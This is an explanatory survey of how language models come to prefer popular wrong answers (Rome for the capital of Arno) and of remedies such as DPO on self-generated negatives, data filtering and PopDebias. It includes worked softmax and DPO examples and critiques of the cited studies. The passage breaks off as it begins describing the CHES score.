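# Training language models against their own most probable wrong answers to correct factual bias

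## How a model comes to prefer a popular wrong answer, and how training can push against it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns facts along with grammar and style, and users can retrieve many of those facts by asking, but recall is uneven. A model will usually name the capital of France correctly, but for an obscure place it may name a famous city that isn't the capital.

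In one family of remedies for this bias, engineers collect the wrong answers to which the model gives high probability and train the model to make them less probable, usually while also training it towards the correct answer. An answer that training makes less probable is called a negative sample, or a self-generated negative if it comes from the model's own output.

### Facts as triples, answers as products

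Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Arno region, capital, Florence). This example comes from *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which trained models against their own popular errors. When asked for the capital of Arno, a model answers Rome instead of Florence. Arno was a department of Napoleon's empire that existed for only a few years after 1808, which is why few texts mention its capital.

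A model has no single stored score for "Florence". At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the text of the question, $o$ is the answer, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $o_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Suppose "Florence" takes two tokens, the first with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.9 given the first. The answer then has probability $0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.018$. If "Rome" is a single token with probability 0.40, it is about 22 times as probable as "Florence".

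Because this score multiplies token probabilities, each of which is at most one, long answers tend to score lower than short ones, whether or not they are true. The score also applies to only one spelling of an answer, so "Firenze" and "Florence" have separate probabilities. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead, so a confidence of 0.4 in that paper is not equivalent to a product of 0.4.

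### When the relation alone decides the answer

To name a place's capital correctly, a model needs to learn P(object | subject, relation), the probability of a city given both the place and the relation "capital of". Liu and colleagues argue that lopsided training text can lead it to learn P(object | relation) instead, the probability given the relation alone. Such a model has learned which cities tend to be capitals, but it ranks them in much the same order for every place. Rome ranks high because Italy comes up so often in the text. This makes Rome a popular answer, meaning one that is frequent for the relation and likely to be given whatever the subject.

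Training may not correct this, because learning a rare fact can lower the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, by very little. If two facts share the same relation and one appears 1,000 times as often as the other, a model that ignores the subject can give the common object a probability of 1000/1001 every time. Its average loss is then about 0.008 (using natural logs), compared with zero for a model that knows both facts.

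The argument of Liu and colleagues has a gap. A model with enough capacity and training would do best by learning both facts, no matter how lopsided the counts. Imbalance makes the shortcut only slightly worse than learning both facts, so some further limit has to stop the model from learning the rarer one.

Training time is one such limit. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and so on. The models first learned the overall distribution of each attribute, which is almost exactly P(object | relation). Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual, and they learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Attention, the mechanism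 by which a model weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one, put little weight on the person's name at first and more during the plateau. It seems fair to infer that if a model sees a fact only a few times in training, it may never learn more than the general statistics.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied frequency directly. Its experiments trained models from scratch on pairs of artificial sequences that shared all but a few tokens. One sequence in each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. As the ratio grew, the models more often answered the rare sequence's prompt with the frequent sequence's answer, although the training data contained no false statements. In the paper's formulation, the probability of an answer given both the shared and the distinctive words degrades towards its probability given the shared words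 alone. In the Arno example, the shared words are "the capital of" and the distinctive word is the name.

The role of attention is less settled. Liu and colleagues state that models come to attend strongly to the relation and weakly to the subject, but they infer this rather than measure it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim indirectly. It derives, for a one-layer model, that a token receives less attention the more varied the answers it appears with. Wang, Shang and colleagues then trained ordinary small models on invented biographies. With either one or five biographies per person, Pythia-160M got the first token of an answer right about 95% of the time on its training sentences. On new sentences about the same people, its accuracy stayed at that level with five biographies but fell to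 15% with one. They attribute the drop to each phrasing appearing with too few different answers when each person has only one biography, which leads the model to rely on the phrasing instead of the name. Because the experiment varied the wording of facts and not their popularity, it shows that this failure can happen but doesn't establish that it happened to Arno.

A simple, direct test is to remove the subject from the prompt. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) replaces it with a meaningless token and records what the model predicts from the relation alone. It found that BERT-base, an early model that fills in blanks, gave "Christian" a probability as high as 90% in the sentence "[X] is affiliated with the … religion". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) had already found that predictions without the subject correlate highly with predictions for the full question. Those models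 are old, but the test works on any model.

Not every popular error would show up in it. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives the example of a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words so often appear together. In that case the subject, Canada, has plenty of influence on the answer, but the relation, "capital of", has too little. Ni and colleagues found both patterns among real errors. A list of a model's own most probable wrong answers includes both kinds, which is one advantage of self-generated negatives over a ready-made list of famous cities.

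### Collecting and selecting the wrong answers

The generic procedure has five steps.

1. Turn the subject and relation into a question or an unfinished sentence, and give it to the model.
2. Collect a ranked list of answers, by beam search or by repeated sampling.
3. Remove the correct answer from the list.
4. Select negatives from what remains.
5. Train the model to make those negatives less probable, usually while making the correct answer more probable.

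Beam search builds several answers in parallel. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the algorithm, which holds a fixed number B of partial answers, each with its accumulated log-probability. It extends each one by every possible next token, keeps the B most probable results and repeats. It then returns B ranked answers, which are only approximately the true top B. Say B is 2 and the most probable first tokens are "Rome" at 0.40, "San" at 0.03 and "Flor" at 0.02. The search drops "Flor" immediately, even if "San" then splits its probability over so many continuations that each resulting answer is less probable than "Florence". A larger B makes such losses rarer but requires more computation.

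Repeated sampling draws complete answers at random according to the model's probabilities and counts how often each one appears. It doesn't require access to the probabilities, but it gives only coarse estimates for unlikely answers. An answer with probability 0.01 has only about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws.

Removing the correct answer from the list is not trivial. If the answer key contains only "Florence", then "Firenze" stays on the list and training will make it less probable. A correct answer treated as wrong in this way is a false negative. Relations with several valid objects, such as a person's occupations, are prone to false negatives.

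Three rules for selecting negatives recur in this literature. A probability cut-off keeps every wrong answer whose probability exceeds a set value, so one question may supply ten negatives and another none. A fixed count keeps the k most probable wrong answers, whatever their probabilities. Liu and colleagues name both options, with 5 and 10 as examples of k. The most-frequent-wrong-answer rule keeps one negative, the error most common in repeated samples. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16 samples per question in *Beyond Reasoning*.

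The rules can select quite different wrong answers. Suppose the model's wrong answers for Arno are Rome, with probability 0.40, Milan (0.06), Pisa (0.03) and Turin (0.0004). A cut-off of 0.05 selects Rome and Milan. A fixed count of four selects all of them, including Turin, which the model would hardly ever say. Choosing the most frequent wrong answer will nearly always select Rome.

Answers are on-policy if they are sampled from the current model, and off-policy if someone else wrote them or if engineers collected them once before training and never updated them. A fixed list of the model's own wrong answers therefore becomes outdated as training changes the model. After some training, Rome may have become much less probable, but training on the list would still penalise it.

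### The two losses

Most of the experiments that follow this recipe use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for training on human judgements of which of two responses is better. For facts, the correct answer takes the place of the preferred response and the negative sample that of the rejected one. The loss is

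$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\big], \qquad g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

In this formula

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer (Florence) and $y_l$ the rejected one (Rome);
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of such training examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it;
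- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$;
- $g_\theta$ is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers under that model, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
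- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A larger value means that a smaller shift satisfies the loss.

At the start, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so the two gaps cancel and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Each update raises the log-probability of Florence and lowers that of Rome. The update's weight shrinks as the model's gap between the two answers widens relative to the copy's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

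The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. This is its weakness for factual work. Suppose training cuts the probability of Rome from 0.40 to 0.004 and also halves that of Florence, the correct answer, from 0.018 to 0.009. With β at 0.1, the loss still falls from 0.693 to about 0.517.

For that reason Liu and colleagues add the ordinary next-token loss, the same one that models minimise in their original training:

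$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\log \pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

Here $z$ is a training text, consisting of the question followed by its correct answer, $|z|$ is its length in tokens, $z_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $z_{<t}$ is the text before that token. This loss has no negatives. It raises the probability of Florence, and other answers lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. The combined loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$.

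### What to measure, and for which goal

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's single chosen answer is correct. The hit ratio at k (HR@k) is the share for which a correct answer appears among k ranked answers. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or zero if there is none. If the correct answer is ranked first for one question, fourth for another and is missing from the list for a third, accuracy is 1/3, the hit ratio is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, about 0.42.

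Liu and colleagues take a high hit ratio with low accuracy as a sign that the model has the fact but ranks it too low. This inference is reasonable for capitals but much weaker for colours, where the 50-answer lists they used could include most possible colours even if the model knew nothing about the subject. They also report the probability of the correct answer, but only for cases where the list contains it. This number can rise while the model loses facts, because facts whose answers fall off the list are no longer counted.

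Locality is the degree to which a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after a change. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of a model that answered "Paris" for the capital of France before an unrelated edit and should still do so afterwards. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates far cases, which share nothing with the changed fact, from near cases, which share its subject, relation or object. It also tests whether a model keeps the other valid answers when a relation has several. Near cases are the main concern when training against popular answers, because a model that has learned not to answer "Rome" to a question about the Arno must still answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy.

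These measures serve three easily confused goals. The first is to memorise the trained facts, so that the model answers Florence after training on Florence. The second is to remove the bias on held-out facts, which did not appear in training in any wording. The third is to leave other knowledge intact.

A model's success at memorising facts is weak evidence that it will recall held-out facts better. Kang and Choi fine-tuned models to memorise rare facts, but the models didn't get better at recalling rare facts outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that models given plain fine-tuning on correct answers learned the training questions quickly but improved little on new ones. To test for more than memorising, they searched for test questions that reworded a trained fact and removed them, which eliminated 310 of the 3,610 questions in one benchmark. Researchers who skip this step,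 or test on the training questions, can't tell whether training has corrected the bias or the model has only memorised answers.

A model can also become less biased on held-out facts without giving more correct answers. Learning about Florence doesn't teach it the capital of some other forgotten department. Making Rome less likely may bring out the correct answer if the model already holds it at low probability, but a model that never learned the fact will give a different wrong city.

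Locality can conflict with removing bias because it measures whether a model's answers stay the same, even if they were wrong. If a model used to answer "Rome" for ten obscure places and now gets four of them right, a strict locality score over those ten questions counts the four corrections as failures. A fair test of damage from this kind of training has to use facts that the model had right beforehand.

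## Two corrections for popularity bias that use no negative samples

Correcting for popularity bias can reduce a model's accuracy on questions whose popular answer is correct. Two studies examined this effect without training a model against wrong answers. Kang and Choi removed the most biased examples from the fine-tuning data. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, adjusted the probabilities the model gave to its answers without changing the model itself.

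### How often a familiar word beats the correct one

Kang and Choi's study, published in October 2023, mainly used GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The training text of these models is public, so Kang and Choi could count how many documents contained a given pair of words. The facts came from LAMA, a benchmark that turns each triple into a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Canada is …". The study covered 41 relations, with 20,662 facts for fine-tuning and 8,856 for testing.

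Each fact received a bias score:

$$\text{score}(s, r, o) = P_{\text{pretrain}}(o \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the correct object. The probability is calculated from document counts and is in effect the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention the object. If 200 documents mention Arno and 10 of them also mention Florence, the fact (Arno region, capital, Florence) scores 0.05. The relation does not affect the score. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744, and GPT-J 6B named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs.

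In 38% of its failures, GPT-J 6B chose a word that co-occurs with the subject more often than the correct word does. The share was 15% when the correct word appeared in at least half but not all of the subject's documents, 42% when it appeared in a quarter to a half, and 95% for the rarest facts, where the correct word appeared in fewer than one in 64.

Part of that rise is arithmetic, because when the correct word almost never appears with the subject, nearly any other plausible word will appear with it more often. But for the rarest facts, the wrong words the model chose appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1% for the correct words. A gap that large is good evidence that the model favored words that often appear with the subject. Correcting this bias could fix at most the 38% of failures in which the wrong word appeared with the subject more often than the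 correct one.

Co-occurrence is also a useful guide to the truth. Kang and Choi tried a rule that picks, from all the objects known for a relation, the one that appears most often with the subject. The rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J 6B did when choosing from the same candidates.

### Removing the most biased examples

To reduce the bias, Kang and Choi removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of fine-tuning facts with the highest scores and fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on the rest. They ranked the facts separately within each relation, because a single ranking could have removed every fact from a relation whose subjects and objects nearly always appear together. The capital relation has 330 training facts, so removing 50% keeps the 165 whose capitals are least often mentioned with the place. For comparison, they trained another model on the same number of randomly chosen facts.

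They then tested both models on the full original training set. At a ratio of 50%, the filtered model did better than the comparison model on rare facts and worse on frequent ones. Much of this difference is probably because the filtered model had trained on most of the rare facts and few of the frequent ones, while the comparison model had trained on about half of each.

Comparing the three filtering ratios is more informative, because the rarest facts mostly stay in the data at every ratio. As the ratio rose, accuracy on frequent facts fell significantly and accuracy on rare facts improved only marginally. Training on high-scoring facts rewards the model for guessing a familiar word, so removing them should weaken the habit. But those facts are also true, and the model no longer learns from the ones that are removed. A low ratio avoids much of this loss but leaves most of the imbalance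 in place.

The gains on rare training facts didn't carry over to held-out facts. The filtered model and the comparison model performed about equally well on held-out facts at every level of co-occurrence.

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) offer a partial explanation: fine-tuning on plainly stated facts mostly teaches a model which words go together. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B on invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those cities are famous for, each stated in ten plain wordings. The model then answered every direct question correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of questions that combined two facts. It also gave a capital nearly the same probability after "is" as after "is not".

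Two changes helped, and neither penalises any answer. One was to state facts indirectly, for example by assigning a colour to each of several cities and then giving only the colour of the capital. This raised the two scores to 98.8% and 92.5%. The other was to fine-tune the model, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original values, and fine-tune it again. This raised the scores to 71.3% and 51.2%. Both gains are in how well the model uses facts it was trained on. The invented cities also have no famous rival, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method would help a model rank Florence above Rome.

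### Six versions of the same question

Abdallah and colleagues measured popularity bias with multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each. An answer's popularity is based on its Wikipedia page views, scaled so that the most popular option in a question scores 1. They then used fixed rules to select the distractors (wrong options) for six versions of each question. The table gives average accuracy for 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, before and after the PopDebias correction.

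| Version | Distractors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular candidates, all more popular than the correct answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the correct answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | The most popular candidate and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 55.9% |
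| Reverse control | Three less popular than the correct answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the above | One very popular and two unpopular; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% | 25.9% |

Before correction, the popular trap didn't lower average accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous distractors are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. Their evidence for the bias is that the wrong options chosen in the trap were almost always more popular than the correct answer. But the trap contains no other kind of wrong option, so a model that guessed at random would produce the same pattern.

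Two further checks were meant to show that the models could answer the questions correctly but were misled by the trap. In one, five models first answered questions from the MuSiQue dataset without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, their accuracy in the trap was only 52.0%. Gemma-2-9B's was 33.5%, almost the same as its 33.6% on all the MuSiQue questions. If a model does no better on questions it has just answered correctly, the multiple-choice format itself is probably causing some of its errors.

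In the other check, 29% of the questions the model got wrong in the trap were ones it got right in the reverse control. These made up 14.8% of all questions. A similar share, 13.8% of all questions, were wrong in the trap but right in the baseline version, which used random distractors. Changing the distractors therefore changes many answers, but the distractors' popularity seems to explain only a small part of this effect.

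Stronger models provide better evidence. On the MuSiQue questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% in the baseline version, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse control. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. Popular distractors therefore lowered these two models' accuracy by six or seven percentage points. The study didn't apply PopDebias to them because the method requires the probability of each option, which most commercial services don't provide.

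### How PopDebias works

PopDebias treats the probability of an option as the product of two things, the model's belief that the option is correct and a bonus for its popularity. It then tries to divide out the bonus. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the central step is

$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}(o_i)}{\max_j \text{Pop}(o_j)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i\,w_i}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j}$$

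where

- $p_i$ is the model's probability for option $o_i$, and $\text{Pop}(o_i)$ is that option's popularity;
- $b$ is the strength of the correction for this question;
- $w_i$ is the option's weight, limited to values between 0 and 1;
- $q_i$ is the corrected probability.

A small regression model sets $b$ for each question. Its inputs are the variance and maximum of the options' popularity, along with the popularity, popularity rank and probability of the option the language model chose. It is trained on about 10% of the questions, with their correct answers, to predict how much more popular the language model's choice is than the correct answer. If it predicts zero or less, $b$ is zero and the probabilities don't change.

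A last step mixes the result with a uniform distribution:

$$\tilde p_i = \gamma\,q_i + \frac{1-\gamma}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options (four), and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. $\gamma$ shrinks as $b$ rises, as the model becomes more confident, and as popularity is concentrated in fewer options. The adjustment lowers the model's confidence but keeps the options in the same order (unless $\gamma$ is 0, when all four tie), so the weights determine which answer ranks first.

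Abdallah and colleagues work through an example with $b$ at 0.732 in which C is the correct answer.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Weight | 0.268 | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.682 |
| Corrected probability | 0.221 | 0.270 | 0.298 | 0.211 |

The correction moves the model's choice from A to C. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so if the answer were A, the same numbers would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Losing a correct answer because it is popular is called over-correction. In this example the choice stays at A as long as $b$ is below about 0.62, so the outcome depends on whether the regression correctly predicts, from popularity and confidence alone, that the popular option is wrong.

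### Why the gains are so large

In the popular trap, PopDebias raised average accuracy by 31.9 percentage points. But the correct answer in the trap is always the least popular of the four options, so anyone who picked the least popular one would score 100% without reading the question. PopDebias has access to the popularity scores that identify that option. Falcon-7B averaged 26.5% before the correction, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 76.2% after it. Reweighting four probabilities can't have taught the model those facts, so most of its correct answers must have come from the popularity scores.

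The 7.2-point gain in the baseline version is a fairer guide, although its questions also tend to have obscure answers. In the largest of the four datasets, the median popularity of the correct answer is 0.087 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Warning the model in the prompt that popular options might be wrong helped much less. On MuSiQue questions in the trap, the warning raised Llama-3-8B's score from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

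### When the popular answer is right

The reverse control was meant to test for over-correction. Average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 45.8%, and none of the 22 models lost accuracy on any of the four datasets. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 6.0 points. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that PopDebias does no harm when popularity and truth agree.

Their formula contradicts this. When the correct answer is the most popular of the four options, it gets the lowest weight, so the correction can only make it less probable relative to the others. The correction can't fix any wrong answers on these questions, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall.

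The improvement must therefore come from questions in which the correct answer wasn't the most popular option. According to an appendix, these questions got into the reverse control because Abdallah and colleagues used the baseline version of any question that had too few unpopular candidates. The popularity figures suggest that this happened often. On MuSiQue, the options the models chose in the reverse control were on average 0.026 more popular than the correct answers, which would be impossible if the correct answer were always the most popular.

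The reported averages for the reverse control mix baseline questions with genuinely reversed ones, so they could hide a loss on the reversed questions. Suppose half of the questions were baseline versions, and accuracy on these rose by 7.2 points, as it did in the baseline itself. Accuracy on the reversed half would then have to fall by about 2.2 points for the overall gain to be 2.5 points. The true proportion could be quite different, but the result doesn't show that there was no harm.

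Both studies therefore leave open the risk of over-correction in any method that suppresses popular answers indiscriminately. With filtering, accuracy on frequent facts fell even though training never penalised a popular answer. The PopDebias formula disadvantages every correct answer that is also the most popular option, unless $b$ is zero.

How much this matters depends on the mix of questions. A method might, for example, correct 30% of the cases where the popular answer is wrong and introduce errors in 5% of those where it is right. If the popular answer is right for 60% of questions, accuracy rises by 9 points (12 gained and 3 lost). If it is right for 90%, accuracy falls by 1.5 points (3 gained and 4.5 lost). A benchmark of mostly obscure answers will make such a method look better than it would be where the obvious answer is usually correct.

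Training against a model's own popular answers, as Liu and colleagues did in *PretrainRL*, could be more selective. It penalises Rome as the answer to a question about Arno, whereas PopDebias marks down whichever options have the most page views. But it could still damage answers to similar questions, such as what the capital of Italy is. To detect that damage, researchers need a separate score for questions whose correct answer is the popular one.

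## Where the probability goes when a wrong answer is penalised

When training makes Rome less probable as the capital of Arno, the lost probability goes to other answers. Most of it goes to answers that were already probable, and Florence, the correct answer, may get almost none. If training penalises an improbable answer instead, Rome can become more probable.

### Penalties on their own

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose for now that each answer is a single token and that training can adjust each logit separately. If $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, then

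$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_l = z_l - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of $\log p_l$ is $1-p_l$ with respect to the answer's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $z_j$. A training step that lowers $\log p_l$ therefore makes these changes, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j \quad (j \neq l)$$

Every logit except the penalised one rises in proportion to its answer's current probability. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta = 2$, chosen to make the effects easy to see.

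| Step | Rome | Milan | Naples | Turin | Florence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Penalise Rome | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Penalise Milan | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Penalise Turin | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Penalise Rome, Milan and Naples (average) | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.008 |

Penalising Rome makes Milan the most probable answer and barely raises Florence's probability. Penalising any other answer raises Rome's logit by 1.2. Penalising Turin backfires because Turin's probability is only 0.04, so most of Rome's gain comes from Milan, Naples and Florence. Penalising Milan lowers Florence's probability almost as much and raises Rome's even further.

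Averaging the penalty over the three most probable wrong answers also strengthens Rome. Each of their logits changes by $\eta(p - 1/3)$, which is positive for Rome. With $k$ equally weighted negatives, the logit of any negative whose probability exceeds $1/k$ rises.

For small steps, an unpenalised answer $i$ becomes more probable exactly when

$$p_i + p_l > \sum_k p_k^2$$

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the distribution is, and here it is 0.434. Florence's probability therefore rises only if the penalised answer has a probability above about 0.42, which only Rome does. Because the sum can't exceed the largest probability, a small penalty on the top answer always raises the probability of every other answer, which isn't guaranteed when the penalty is on a lower-ranked answer.

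But the top answer changes during training. After one penalty, Rome is second, at 0.31, behind Milan. Penalising Rome again raises Milan to 0.79 and lowers Florence to 0.008. If training penalises Milan instead, Rome returns to 0.58 and Florence stays at 0.012. Updating the negative to the current top wrong answer avoids the drop in Florence's probability, but penalties alone still raise a correct answer that starts at 0.01 very little.

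When training penalises an improbable answer, probability shifts to the answer that was already most probable. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They proved that, in a simple setting, a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and raises that of the most probable other answer. They ran a toy test with 50 classes, in which the model favoured classes 5 to 11, and class 11 most of all. When they penalised class 11, its probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the rest hardly changed. When they penalised class 42, whose probability was about 0.00001, the probability of class 11 rose sharply and that of every other class fell.

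### Pairing the penalty with the correct answer

In a DPO pair, the gradients for the correct answer $w$ and the wrong answer $l$ both contain the terms $-p_j$, but with opposite signs. If both answers are single tokens, these terms cancel and only two logits move:

$$\Delta z_w = +\eta\beta(1-a), \qquad \Delta z_l = -\eta\beta(1-a)$$

Here $a = \sigma(\beta(g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}))$ starts at one half and approaches 1 as the model separates the two answers. No other logit rises, so Florence must gain probability, and a penalty on Turin can no longer push Rome up. The next table starts from the same probabilities and moves both logits by 2. Its last row shows ordinary next-token training on Florence with $\eta = 2$.

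| Step | Rome | Milan | Naples | Turin | Florence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence preferred to Rome | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Florence preferred to Turin | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Florence alone, no negative | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Rome is a better negative than Turin because it has more probability to redistribute. But training on Florence alone raises Florence's probability just as much, since it lowers every rival in proportion to that rival's probability. In this example, using Rome as a negative mainly lowers Rome's probability further, and much of what Rome loses goes to Milan.

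### Longer answers

The cancellation depends on both answers being drawn from the same softmax. They are at the first token, but after the answers diverge, each continues from different text and so has its own softmax. Suppose the correct answer is "Florence", split into "Flor" and "ence", and the wrong one is "San Marino". After "San", only the penalty on "Marino" acts, so the most probable alternative continuation gains probability. If both answers begin with "San", the pair has no effect on the probability of that first token.

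Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses and tracked the log-probabilities of various responses to 500 of the prompts. The gap between preferred and rejected responses widened, as intended, but both became less probable during training, and so did rephrasings of them.

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the most probable token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point, and added up the log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, so the model's predictions became more concentrated. But because these tokens don't necessarily form a sentence, the total doesn't identify a particular response that gained the probability.

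To remedy this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when the penalties began. After four passes of DPO, the model's responses beat those of the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, and in 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. Before DPO, both figures were 47%. A popular wrong answer is already probable, so it shouldn't need this extra fine-tuning.

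The same reasoning led Ren and Sutherland to expect less harm from on-policy negatives. Responses sampled from the model being trained are usually probable under that model, whereas responses written by people or other models often have low probability. They didn't track the dynamics of on-policy DPO, because its responses keep changing.

The softmax calculation supports their expectation, provided that sampling determines how often each wrong answer is penalised. Rome would then receive 60 penalties in every 100 draws and Turin only 4. If all wrong answers receive the same penalty, the average gradient is

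$$\sum_{l \neq w} p_l \nabla \log p_l = \nabla(1-p_w) = -\nabla p_w$$

Lowering the wrong answers in these proportions is the same as raising the probability of the correct one, so on average there is no squeezing. But the step is tiny. With $\eta = 2$, the probability of Florence rises from 0.0100 to 0.0103. Penalising the top $k$ wrong answers equally can still cause squeezing, even if the list comes from the current model.

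### Shared weights and likelihood displacement

Training can't adjust a real model's logits one at a time. Each logit is the inner product of the token's output vector and a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the output vectors of the correct and wrong tokens, which changes the logits of other tokens too.

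Suppose the output vectors are (1, 1) for Florence, (2, 0) for Rome and (0, 2) for Vienna. Florence's vector minus Rome's is (−1, 1). Adding this to the hidden state lowers Rome's logit by 2, raises Vienna's by 2 and leaves Florence's unchanged. If no other logit changes, Florence loses probability whenever Vienna's initial probability is more than about 14% of Rome's.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the preferred answer becomes less probable even as the training loss falls. They produced it with one prompt and single-token answers, a setting where it would be impossible if each token's logit could be adjusted separately. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After initial fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell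 from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as "yes".

In these examples the preferred token started with a probability of at least 0.65, so the rejected one must have been much less probable. A popular error is the reverse, with the wrong answer at 0.60 and the correct one at 0.01. The experiments show that displacement can happen with single tokens, but not how large it would be for Rome and Florence.

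A more general condition comes from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,c\,\big(\lVert \nabla_w \rVert^2 - \nabla_w \cdot \nabla_l\big)$$

where

- $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights;
- $c$ is the positive weight that DPO gives to the pair.

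The preferred answer loses probability when the inner product of its gradient and the rejected answer's gradient exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. This can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer.

Razin and colleagues developed a score for spotting risky pairs, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

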